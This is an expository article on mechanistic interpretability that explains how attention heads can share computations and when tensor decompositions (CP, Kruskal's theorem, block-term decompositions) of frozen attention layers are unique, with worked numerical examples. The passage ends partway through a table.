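# Decomposing attention layers whose computations are spread across several heads

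## Attention heads and what it means for them to share a computation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and runs the vectors through a stack of layers. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token position separately. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights.

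Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, usually study attention one head at a time. Heads may not be the right units to study, because a computation may be spread over several heads, each of which may also take part in other computations. Tensor decomposition, which writes a multi-way array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, might separate these computations. How well it works depends on when a decomposition is unique and on what trained attention layers contain.

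### What an attention layer computes

The residual stream at position $i$ is a vector, written $x_i$. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) splits the work of a head into two operations with separate weights, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines what it moves.

To choose where to attend, the head multiplies $x_i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position up to and including $i$ by a key matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_{\text{head}}$, is the attention score. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one:

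$$A^h_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s^h_{ij})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(s^h_{ik})},\qquad s^h_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top W^h_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},\qquad W^h_{QK}=(W^h_Q)^\top W^h_K .$$

The matrix $A^h$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, and $W^h_{QK}$ is its QK circuit.

To move information, the head compresses each $x_j$ into a value vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers with a value matrix $W_V$, averages the values using the weights in the pattern, and expands the result back to full size with an output matrix $W_O$. The product $W^h_{OV}=W^h_O W^h_V$ is the OV circuit. Summing over heads gives the output of the layer at position $i$:

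$$y_i=\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,W^h_{OV}\,x_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues write the sum over heads as $\sum_h A^h\otimes W^h_{OV}$, where $A^h$ mixes positions and $W^h_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position. Most code stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. This gives the same numbers as splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products.

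The OV circuit is a large matrix of low rank. The small models in the 2021 paper typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a residual stream of 768, so each OV circuit was a 768 by 768 matrix whose outputs spanned at most 64 dimensions. If we ignore the normalisation before the layer, the layer is nonlinear only because the attention patterns depend on the residual stream, through the query-key product and the softmax. Freezing the patterns, which means recording them on some input and holding them at those values, therefore makes the layer a linear function of the residual stream.

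A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a residual stream with two dimensions, three tokens $x_1=(1,0)$, $x_2=(0,1)$ and $x_3=(1,1)$, and two heads of dimension one:

| | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_V$ | $W_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(\ln 2,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1)^\top$ |
| Head 2 | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ \ln 2)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ -1)^\top$ |

At the third token both heads have a query of 1. The keys of head 1 are $\ln 2$, 0 and $\ln 2$, which exponentiate to 2, 1 and 2, so its attention weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The same calculation gives head 2 weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The values are 1, 0 and 1 in both heads. Their weighted average is 0.8 in head 1, which writes $(0,\ 0.8)$, and 0.6 in head 2, which writes $(0.6,\ -0.6)$. The layer adds $(0.6,\ 0.2)$ to the residual stream, which goes from $(1,1)$ to $(1.6,\ 1.2)$. Even here, neither head alone produces the 0.2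 in the second coordinate, which is the sum of 0.8 from head 1 and $-0.6$ from head 2.

### Why researchers began with heads

Heads in the same layer interact only when their outputs are added together. One can plot each head's attention pattern and delete a head without touching the weights of the others. Elhage and colleagues also found heads with simple functions in small models. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one and copy its identity forward. Induction heads, which they found in models with two attention layers, use the output of previous-token heads. If "Harry Potter" has occurred in a text and "Harry" comes up again, the induction head attends to "Potter", because the token before it was "Harry", and raises the probability of "Potter" as the next token. This worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which word usually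 follows which don't help.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes both heads in terms of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. A previous-token head turns the feature for X into a feature for "the previous token was X". An induction head's QK circuit matches this feature with a current token X, and its OV circuit turns the feature for the token it attends to into a feature for predicting that token next.

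Results on larger models also seemed to support treating the head as a unit of computation. *HydraHead* (2026) reviews studies that identified positional, syntactic and rare-word heads and could prune most of the others with negligible loss of quality. But He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite a study that failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* gives some reasons why a head can be hard to interpret: it may have several jobs, it may hold one part of a circuit that spans heads, or the analyst may have divided the layer in the wrong places.

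### Polysemantic, distributed, redundant and superposed heads

Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store extra features if few are active at once, with small errors, known as interference, when features overlap. In attention, the hypothetical counterpart of a feature is the attentional feature, a single unit with its own rule for where to attend and what information to move. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) expect such a unit to look roughly like a head, though nobody yet knows what attentional features look like in general.

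A polysemantic head carries out several unrelated behaviours. To build one, pick perpendicular directions $a$, $n$, $l$ and $r$ that mark adjectives, nouns, opening brackets and closing brackets, and give a head of dimension two the circuits

$$W_{QK}=c\,(n a^\top+r\,l^\top),\qquad W_{OV}=u\,a^\top+w\,l^\top,$$

with $c$ large and $u$ perpendicular to $w$. At a noun the head attends to an earlier adjective and writes $u$. At a closing bracket it attends to the opening one and writes $w$. A later layer that reads along $u$ picks up nothing about brackets, and no other head is involved.

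Luger and colleagues generalize from this kind of geometry that a head, unlike an MLP neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition, because its output has many dimensions. A neuron only adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it responds to both adjectives and brackets, it writes the same direction for both, and later layers need other neurons to tell the cases apart. They count that as superposition by definition.

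The claim about neurons fails under a narrower definition of superposition. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reserves the term for networks with more features than dimensions, and describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. The network approximates the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$ and subtracts. Its neurons look polysemantic because they fire when either number is large, but the problem has only two dimensions, so the network isn't short of room. Models also don't always use other neurons to tell a polysemantic neuron's meanings apart. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron that responded to three unrelated contexts, which the rest of the residual stream separated but no other neuron did. In a variant where the researchers prevented the model from using the residual stream this way, one neuron fired weakly on personal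 pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model used the strength of the signal to tell them apart. It is still true that a neuron can only write varying amounts along a single direction, whereas a head can write in up to $d_{\text{head}}$ independent directions.

In a distributed computation, several heads contribute to one result. One example is the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) reports an observation by Viswanathan that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute it. Two heads can compute it together. One attends strongly to any position that holds a 1 and copies the bit it finds, so it outputs 1 if either bit is 1, which is "or". The other attends strongly to any position that holds a 0 and copies that bit, so it outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, which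 is "and". Subtracting "and" from "or" gives exclusive-or. Each head can be understood alone, though neither computes the result. Luger and colleagues decline to count a known group of line-breaking heads as superposition because each of those heads similarly makes sense by itself, even though together they implement something complex.

Trained networks do share work in this way when the task allows it. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, so that the correct computation was known in advance. The models kept the factors in perpendicular parts of the residual stream, but the heads did not have to follow the same division. In some runs a factor was handled by one head, and in others heads served several factors, because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions. The evidence for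 language models is less direct. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that most learned components of the query and key matrices have weight in every head, and treats this as weak evidence that computations are distributed across heads.

Redundant heads perform the same computation. If two heads have the same pattern $A$ and each has the OV circuit $\tfrac12 W$, together they contribute $A\otimes W$. Splitting $W$ nine tenths to one tenth, or giving all of it to one head, would produce the same output. Doubling one head therefore makes up for deleting the other, which is not possible for the exclusive-or pair. Redundancy also makes single heads harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues warn that a head may give a token pair zero weight only because another head already handles that pair. Pruning results are similarly ambiguous, because a head that researchers can remove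 without hurting performance may duplicate another head, or it may never have done much.

Attention superposition in the strict sense requires that a layer has more attentional features than heads and that these features overlap across heads and interfere. The pressure towards it comes from a limitation that Elhage and colleagues observed in one-layer models. A head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also promote "bay" after "keep … in", because the OV circuit acts on "keep" alone, whichever word the head attends from. A larger head dimension does not help. In an example with two heads and a third phrase, "keep … on track", head 1 adds 3, −3 and 2 to the scores of "mind", "bay" and "track" when it attends to "keep", and head 2 adds −3, 3 and 2.

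| Current word | Attends to "keep" | mind | bay | track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | head 1 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| at | head 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| on | both heads | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The correct word scores highest in every row, so two heads implement three rules, but "track" also gets an unwanted 2 in the upper rows. Someone who studied only head 2 would call it a "bay" head and be unable to explain its activity after "on". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), which proposed the idea after toy models with too few heads behaved similarly, gives the same warning about interpreting one head in isolation.

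The literature uses the term "attention superposition" more loosely than this. As He and colleagues describe it, one unit is spread over several heads and several units sit inside one head. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, defines it simply as features spread across heads. Under that definition, a distributed computation counts as attention superposition even if the layer has heads to spare. The difference matters when weighing evidence, because finding that a behaviour draws on four heads doesn't show whether the model has run out of heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attentional features are spread over several heads, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example from a real language model.

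### Tensors, and the question they raise

A tensor is an array of numbers, and its order is the number of indices it has. A vector has order one and a matrix order two. Fixing one index of an order-three tensor leaves a matrix, called a slice. The outer product of three vectors, $u\circ v\circ c$, is the order-three tensor with entries $u_a v_b c_h$, and *Randomized Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2025) calls a tensor of this form rank-one. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products of two vectors that add up to it, which equals the number of independent directions in its output. Tensor rank is defined the same way, with one vector per index in each outer product. As the *Tensor Cookbook* (2026) notes, writing a tensor as a sum of $R$ outer products proves only that its rank is at most $R$, since a shorter sum may exist.

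Stacking the OV circuits of a layer gives an order-three tensor with one slice per head. In the two-head example the slices are

$$W^1_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^2_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Write $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(0,1)$. In each term below, the left vector is the direction written, the middle one is the direction read, and the right one lists how much each head contributes:

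$$T=e_2\circ e_1\circ(1,0)\;+\;(e_1-e_2)\circ e_1\circ(0,1)$$

$$T=e_1\circ e_1\circ(0,1)\;+\;e_2\circ e_1\circ(1,-1)$$

The upper line has one term per head. In the lower line, the left term uses head 2 to copy the first coordinate into itself, and contributes $(0.6,\ 0)$ at the third token. The right term uses both heads with opposite signs, so its attention pattern is the difference of theirs (weights 0.2, −0.2 and 0). It writes the first coordinate into the second and contributes $(0,\ 0.2)$. The total is again $(0.6,\ 0.2)$.

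The slices are not multiples of each other, so the tensor has rank two and neither sum can be written with fewer terms. Both sums reproduce the layer exactly, and the tensor's entries give no reason to prefer the one whose terms correspond to the heads. The alternative exists because both heads read the same coordinate, and many tensors have no such alternative. We therefore need to know whether trained attention layers meet conditions that single out one decomposition, and whether its terms are computations the model actually performs.

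## When a tensor decomposition is unique

A matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many factorisations. Suppose $M=AB^\top$, so that $M$ is a sum of $R$ outer products, one for each matching pair of columns in $A$ and $B$. Any invertible $R\times R$ matrix $S$ gives another sum of the same length:

$$M=AB^\top=(AS)(S^{-1}B^\top).$$

For example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=(1,0)\circ(2,0)+(0,1)\circ(0,1)=(1,0)\circ(2,-1)+(1,1)\circ(0,1),$$

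and the entries of $M$ give no reason to prefer either sum.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids this problem by constraining the vectors. It writes $M$ as a sum of terms $\sigma_r\,u_r\circ v_r$ with positive weights $\sigma_r$, where the $u_r$ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, as do the $v_r$. If the weights all differ, this sum is unique apart from the order of the terms and flipping the signs of $u_r$ and $v_r$ together. Here it is $2\,e_1\circ e_1+e_2\circ e_2$, with $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(0,1)$. If two weights are equal, as in the identity matrix, their vectors can be rotated to give another such sum, so the decomposition is no longer unique.

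Requiring orthogonal vectors picks out one decomposition, but not necessarily the one that produced $M$. If some process had produced $M$ by adding $(1,0)\circ(2,-1)$ and $(1,1)\circ(0,1)$, the SVD would return neither term, because their vectors aren't perpendicular.

### Why a third index helps

Suppose the same process also produced another matrix from the same two terms, with twice as much of $(1,1)\circ(0,1)$. We then have two slices of an order-three tensor:

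$$T_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_2T_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $T_2T_1^{-1}$, the directions that it only stretches, are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are the left vectors of the two terms. The eigenvectors of $T_2^\top T_1^{-\top}$ are the right vectors, $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. So two slices determine terms that one slice could not, and we don't have to assume that the vectors are perpendicular.

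A CP decomposition writes an $I\times J\times K$ tensor as a sum of outer products,

$$T=\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r\circ b_r\circ c_r,$$

with as few terms as possible. It is essentially unique if the only freedom left is to reorder the terms and to rescale vectors inside a term, for instance by doubling $a_r$ and halving $b_r$. Every slice then has the form $T_k=AD_kB^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $D_k$ lists how much of each term the slice contains. If $A$ and $B$ are square and invertible, $T_2T_1^{-1}=A\,D_2D_1^{-1}A^{-1}$, so the columns of $A$ are eigenvectors and the ratios between the two slices' amounts are the eigenvalues. Distinct eigenvalues fix the eigenvectors up to length. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2015), in *Canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors*, trace this result back to Kronecker and Weierstrass. In its general form it requires that the $a_r$ are linearly independent,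 that the $b_r$ are too, and that no two $c_r$ are proportional.

### Kruskal's theorem

Requiring linear independence limits the number of terms to the dimension of the space. Kruskal's theorem allows more terms. It uses the k-rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest $k$ such that every $k$ vectors from the list are linearly independent. Ordinary rank is the largest $k$ such that some $k$ vectors from the list are linearly independent. The list $(1,0),(0,1),(1,1)$ has rank two and k-rank two. Replacing $(1,1)$ with $(2,0)$ leaves the rank at two but lowers the k-rank to one, because $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are proportional.

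Write $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_C$ for the k-ranks of the three lists of vectors. If

$$k_A+k_B+k_C\ge 2R+2,$$

the tensor has rank $R$ and its CP decomposition is essentially unique.

The condition holds, for example, when the $a_r$, the $b_r$ and the $c_r$ are all the same list: the four standard basis vectors of a four-dimensional space together with $(1,1,1,1)$. Any four of the five vectors are independent, so each k-rank is four. The k-ranks add up to 12, the minimum the theorem requires for five terms. The $4\times4\times4$ tensor therefore has a unique decomposition into five terms, more than any of its dimensions. According to *Kruskal's theorem* (2009), the theorem covers at most $\tfrac32n-1$ terms for an $n\times n\times n$ tensor.

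The tensor in the two-head example does not meet the condition. One of its decompositions is $e_2\circ e_1\circ(1,0)+(e_1-e_2)\circ e_1\circ(0,1)$, whose k-ranks are 2, 1 and 2. They add up to 5, but a decomposition with two terms requires at least 6. Since both terms have $e_1$ in the middle, the tensor is really a matrix in its other two indices, and we can insert an invertible matrix as before to get other decompositions.

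The theorem is easiest to prove when the $c_r$ are linearly independent, so that $k_C=R$ and the condition becomes $k_A+k_B\ge R+2$. Multiply each slice by a number of our choice and add the results. This mixture of slices is a matrix $\sum_r\lambda_r\,a_r\circ b_r$, and because the $c_r$ are independent we can give the amounts $\lambda_r$ any values we like. A mixture in which $w$ of the amounts are nonzero has rank at least

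$$\min(w,k_A)+\min(w,k_B)-w,$$

which under Kruskal's condition is at least two whenever $w$ is at least two. The only mixtures of rank one are therefore multiples of the original matrices $a_r\circ b_r$. Now suppose someone proposes another decomposition with $R$ terms or fewer. Its matrices must span the same $R$-dimensional space of mixtures, so each of them is a mixture of rank one, and hence one of the originals up to scale. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, prove the general theorem by studying low-rank mixtures in a similar way.

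The condition given in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) for tensors with $N$ indices is that the k-ranks must add up to at least $2R+N-1$. A matrix would need a sum of at least $2R+1$, but its two k-ranks add up to at most $2R$, so no matrix meets the condition.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary in general (*A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, 2009). One weakness is that k-rank depends on the worst subset of vectors. If any three vectors lie in a common plane, the k-rank is at most two, however well spread the others are. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) replaces the k-rank requirement with a weaker one on ordinary ranks.

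### Generic uniqueness

A decomposition is generically unique if it is unique with probability one when we draw the entries of all its vectors from a continuous distribution. Kruskal's condition has to guarantee uniqueness for every arrangement of vectors with the given k-ranks, including exceptional ones. Random vectors form those exceptional arrangements with probability zero, so generic results allow more terms.

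When the $c_r$ are independent, we can estimate how many more by counting dimensions. The proof above works as long as the space of mixtures contains no rank-one matrices besides the original ones. A rank-one $I\times J$ matrix takes $I+J-1$ numbers to specify, while a general matrix takes $IJ$, so having rank one amounts to satisfying

$$IJ-(I+J-1)=(I-1)(J-1)$$

constraints. We should expect stray rank-one matrices in an $R$-dimensional space of mixtures only when $R$ is larger than this. The estimate is correct. Domanov and De Lathauwer report that for $R=K$ the bound $R\le(I-1)(J-1)$ guarantees generic uniqueness, and that over the complex numbers uniqueness generically fails beyond it.

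They also give a condition for a specific tensor that is easier to check. A mixture has rank one exactly when all its $2\times2$ determinants are zero. Each determinant is a sum over pairs of terms, where the pair $(r,s)$ contributes $\lambda_r\lambda_s$ times a determinant made from $a_r$ and $a_s$, times one made from $b_r$ and $b_s$. Each pair therefore has a list of products of these two determinants, with one product for each choice of rows and columns. If the lists for different pairs are linearly independent, the sums are all zero only when every $\lambda_r\lambda_s$ is zero, which leaves at most one term in the mixture. For $I=J=10$ and enough slices, Kruskal's condition covers up to 18 random terms, the determinant condition 64, and the generic bound 81.

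When there are fewer slices than terms, we can test for uniqueness by comparing the number of free parameters with the number of entries. Each term has $I+J+K-2$ free parameters, so we need $R(I+J+K-2)<IJK$. *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (2014) shows that for complex tensors with at most 15,000 entries, this inequality correctly determines whether a generic tensor with $R$ terms has a unique decomposition, apart from a list of exceptions. A $10\times10\times10$ tensor can then have a unique decomposition with up to 35 terms, compared with 14 under Kruskal's condition.

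Generic uniqueness doesn't guarantee that a particular tensor's decomposition is unique, though. Two random vectors are never exactly proportional, but a structured tensor can easily contain a proportional pair, as in the two-head example.

### Tucker decomposition

A Tucker decomposition lets every $a_p$ combine with every $b_q$ and every $c_s$:

$$T=\sum_{p,q,s}g_{pqs}\;a_p\circ b_q\circ c_s.$$

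The numbers $g_{pqs}$ form a smaller tensor, the core. CP decomposition is the special case in which the core is zero except where $p=q=s$.

This flexibility makes the factors non-unique again, as they are for matrices. We can replace the matrix $A$, whose columns are the $a_p$, with $AS$ for any invertible $S$, multiply the core by $S^{-1}$ along its $p$ index, and get the same tensor. With a CP decomposition, most choices of $S$ would create nonzero entries off the core's diagonal, so the result would no longer be a CP decomposition. A Tucker decomposition with the smallest possible core therefore determines the spaces that the $a_p$, $b_q$ and $c_s$ span, but not the vectors themselves.

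*A multilinear singular value decomposition* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) extends the SVD to tensors. This version makes the vectors for each index perpendicular and constrains the core. As with matrices, these constraints pick one convenient decomposition from many equivalent ones, but they aren't evidence that the data came from perpendicular parts. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that one can't directly interpret the vectors or the core values of a Tucker decomposition.

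### Block terms

De Lathauwer (2008), in *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms*, introduced decompositions whose terms are larger than a single outer product but more restricted than a full Tucker core. The relevant kind here pairs a low-rank matrix with a vector:

$$T=\sum_{r=1}^{R}E_r\circ c_r,\qquad E_r=A_rB_r^\top,$$

where $A_r$ and $B_r$ have $L_r$ columns each and $E_r$ has rank $L_r$. The literature says that such a block has multilinear rank $(1,L,L)$, or $(L,L,1)$ if the vector comes last as it does here. Essential uniqueness means that we can only reorder the blocks and rescale $E_r$ against $c_r$. The columns of $A_r$ and $B_r$ remain free, because $E_r$ is itself a matrix with many factorisations.

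We could also split each block into $L_r$ outer products that all share the vector $c_r$, as Tensorlab's *Decomposition in multilinear rank-(L_r,L_r,1) terms* explains. If any block has rank two or more, the repeated vector makes the k-rank of the third list equal to one, so Kruskal's condition fails. The CP decomposition is in fact not unique, but the blocks can still be unique because the ambiguity may lie entirely inside them.

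De Lathauwer's sufficient condition has three parts. The columns of all the $A_r$ together must be linearly independent, the columns of all the $B_r$ together must be linearly independent, and no two $c_r$ may be proportional. The proof repeats the eigenvalue argument with blocks. Restrict the slices to the spaces that the columns span, so that the stacked matrices $A=[A_1\cdots A_R]$ and $B=[B_1\cdots B_R]$ become square and invertible. Then take two random mixtures of slices, with weights $f$ and $g$:

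$$M_f=A\,D_f\,B^\top,\qquad M_g=A\,D_g\,B^\top,\qquad M_fM_g^{-1}=A\,D_fD_g^{-1}A^{-1}.$$

Here $D_f$ is diagonal, with the entry $f\cdot c_r$ repeated once for each column of block $r$. Block $r$ therefore has the eigenvalue $(f\cdot c_r)/(g\cdot c_r)$, repeated $L_r$ times, and different blocks have different eigenvalues because no two $c_r$ are proportional. The number of repeats gives the size of the block, and the columns of $A_r$ span the eigenspace. Projecting $M_g$ onto that eigenspace, along the other eigenspaces, gives $E_r$ up to scale. The vector $c_r$ follows from how much of $E_r$ each slice contains.

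### Relaxed conditions for blocks

De Lathauwer's condition works with as few as two slices, but the matrices must have at least as many rows, and at least as many columns, as the sum of the blocks' ranks. A Kruskal-type version, also due to De Lathauwer, is less strict when the blocks have equal rank. It counts whole blocks instead of single vectors. The count $k'$ is the largest number such that any $k'$ blocks have columns that are all linearly independent of one another. If $k'_A+k'_B+k_C\ge2R+2$, the vectors $c_r$ are unique, and if the $c_r$ are also linearly independent, the blocks are unique too.

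Domanov and De Lathauwer's *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) gives conditions that still allow a solution by eigenvalues when neither $A$ nor $B$ has independent columns. The method looks for a vector $v$ that is perpendicular to the columns of every $B_s$ except those of one block $B_r$. Multiplying the tensor by $v$ along its middle index then leaves a single outer product, $(E_rv)\circ c_r$, which gives $c_r$. Such a vector exists for every block if the middle dimension always exceeds the combined rank of the other blocks. For $A$, it is enough that any $R-\rho+2$ of the $A_r$ together have independent columns, where $\rho$ is the rank of the list of $c_r$. If the $c_r$ are independent, this means any two blocks. If the $c_r$ are dependent, every $\rho$ of them must be independent, and any $R-\rho+2$ of the $B_r$ must together have independent columns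 as well.

Domanov and De Lathauwer also extended the dimension count from the CP case. A matrix of rank at most $L$ satisfies $(I-L)(J-L)$ constraints, and $R$ random blocks of equal rank $L$ are unique if $R$ is no larger than this number or the number of slices. The conditions differ a great deal in how much room they need. The table shows matrix sizes that are just large enough for ten random blocks of rank five in a tensor with ten slices, so that lowering either dimension by one would break the condition:

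| Condition | Dimensions $I$ and $J$ | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|
| Independent columns in $A$ and in $B$ | 50 and 50 | yes |
| Kruskal-type condition with $k'$ | 30 and 30 | no |
| Relaxed condition of Domanov and De Lathauwer | 10 and 46 | yes |
| Dimension count | 8 and 9 | no |

Grouping terms into blocks can also restore uniqueness. A $3\times3\times5$ tensor built from five random outer products has exactly six CP decompositions. If two of the outer products share their vector along one of the indices of size three, they form a block of rank two. Domanov and De Lathauwer show that the decomposition into this block and the three remaining outer products is then unique.

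Blocks that overlap can cause trouble. For any two blocks,

$$E_1\circ c_1+E_2\circ c_2=(E_1-E_2)\circ c_1+E_2\circ(c_1+c_2).$$

The right-hand side is usually not a valid alternative, because the rank of $E_1-E_2$ is too high. But if $E_1$ and $E_2$ have rank three and share two of their three outer products, the shared parts cancel in $E_1-E_2$, leaving a rank of two, which is within the limit. In Domanov and De Lathauwer's example of this kind, the pair has exactly three decompositions. Uniqueness requires every combination of two or more blocks to have a higher rank than any block in it.

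Counting parameters is not a reliable test of uniqueness for block decompositions either. Three random blocks of rank three in an $8\times7\times2$ tensor have 111 free parameters for 112 entries, yet Domanov and De Lathauwer prove that infinitely many decompositions exist. The vectors $c_r$ are still unique in this example, so we can know how much each block contributes to each slice without knowing the blocks themselves.

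### Noise and approximate fits

All these theorems assume that the tensor equals the sum exactly. A tensor of measured or trained numbers rarely does, so in practice people choose the number of terms and look for the closest fit. The tensor's rank doesn't help with this choice, because noise changes it and computing it is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Even a tensor with an exact and unique decomposition can be hard to fit. Domanov and De Lathauwer give a $3\times7\times12$ tensor of rank 12 for which step-by-step optimisation may need many restarts, while their algebraic method takes less than a second.

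Small errors in the data can cause large errors in the terms if the terms are nearly parallel. In the example with two slices, the amounts of the two terms were $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Adding 0.01 to the upper right entry of $T_2$ moves the recovered vector $(1,1)$ to $(1.01,1)$. Now change the amounts to $(1,1)$ and $(1,1.01)$, so that the slices are almost equal:

$$T_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.01\\0&1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

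The same error of 0.01 now moves $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, because the displacement is the error divided by the gap between the two eigenvalues, which is only 0.01. Kruskal's condition does not distinguish the two cases, because every k-rank is two in both. The k-rank here depends only on whether any two vectors are proportional, not on how close they are to proportional.

Well-conditioned problems tolerate noise better. Domanov and De Lathauwer tested their 2018 method on 100 random $3\times8\times8$ tensors with blocks of rank two, three and four. They gave the algorithm the number of blocks and the sum of their ranks. It found the right block sizes for 79 tensors when the noise was 10% as large as the signal, and for 96 when it was about 3%. The errors in the recovered terms were about as large as the errors in the data. However, they had excluded tensors whose matrix forms were badly conditioned,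 so the results don't apply to nearly parallel terms.

Sometimes there isn't a closest fit at all. For two independent vectors $a$ and $b$, the tensor $a\circ a\circ b+a\circ b\circ a+b\circ a\circ a$ has rank three, but it is the limit of sums with two terms:

$$n\left(a+\tfrac1n b\right)\circ\left(a+\tfrac1n b\right)\circ\left(a+\tfrac1n b\right)-n\;a\circ a\circ a .$$

As $n$ grows, the error shrinks towards zero, so every fit with two terms has a better one. The two terms also grow without limit, become nearly parallel and almost cancel. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it arbitrarily well, which is two here. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz proved that border rank equals rank whenever the k-ranks add up to at least $2R+1$, so a tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition cannot be approximated arbitrarily well with fewer terms than its rank.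 This applies to the exact tensor, and a noisy copy may still lack a best fit with $R$ terms. Tarasov and colleagues note that, for any fixed number of terms above one, tensors without a best fit can fill a positive volume of the space. Limiting the size of the terms guarantees that a best fit exists, but for these tensors that fit depends on the limit.

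## What tensor decomposition recovers from an attention layer

Once we freeze the attention patterns, the layer is itself a tensor. If $W^h$ stands for the OV circuit of head $h$, whatever the layer moves from position $j$ to position $i$ passes through a single matrix,

$$M_{ij}=\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,W^h .$$

With a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, each $M_{ij}$ is $d\times d$. Stacking these matrices for all pairs of positions gives an order-three tensor. If $a_h$ is the pattern $A^h$ unrolled into one long vector and $H$ is the number of heads, the tensor is

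$$T=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W^h\circ a_h .$$

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman et al., 2026) starts from the same sum and builds a tensor for a whole transformer. We can append attention patterns from other texts to each $a_h$, because the OV circuits are the same in every text.

This is a block decomposition of the kind De Lathauwer introduced, with one block of rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$ for each head.

### Mixing heads

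Without the limit on rank, there would always be other decompositions into $H$ blocks. Take any invertible $H\times H$ matrix $S$ and define new patterns and new OV circuits by

$$a'_g=\sum_h S_{hg}\,a_h,\qquad W'^g=\sum_h (S^{-1})_{gh}\,W^h .$$

As in a matrix factorisation, $S$ cancels against its inverse, which leaves $T$ unchanged. With two heads and the average pattern $p=\tfrac12(a_1+a_2)$, for example,

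$$W^1\circ a_1+W^2\circ a_2=2W^1\circ p+(W^2-W^1)\circ a_2 .$$

The average of two attention patterns has positive weights that add up to one, so $p$ looks like an ordinary pattern. The matrix $W^2-W^1$ may be an obstacle, because a head can implement it only if its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$.

Two heads of dimension one in a two-dimensional residual stream show both outcomes. Suppose $W^1=e_1e_1^\top$ and $W^2=e_2e_2^\top$, so that each head copies one coordinate into itself. A mixture of the two is

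$$w_1W^1+w_2W^2=\begin{pmatrix}w_1&0\\0&w_2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank two unless one of the weights is zero. No head of dimension one can implement it, so these heads cannot be mixed. We can reorder them, but we can't even rescale them if we insist that the attention weights add up to one.

Now suppose that both heads write to the same direction: $W^1=e_1e_1^\top$ and $W^2=e_1e_2^\top$. Every mixture has the form $e_1(w_1,w_2)$ and has rank one, so any invertible $S$ gives another valid pair of heads. We can check this on the three tokens from the opening example, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with the attention weights from the third token:

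| | Attention weights | OV circuit | Written along $e_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head 1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $e_1e_1^\top$ | 0.8 |
| Original head 2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | $e_1e_2^\top$ | 0.8 |
| Mixed head 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | $2\,e_1e_1^\top$ | 1.4 |
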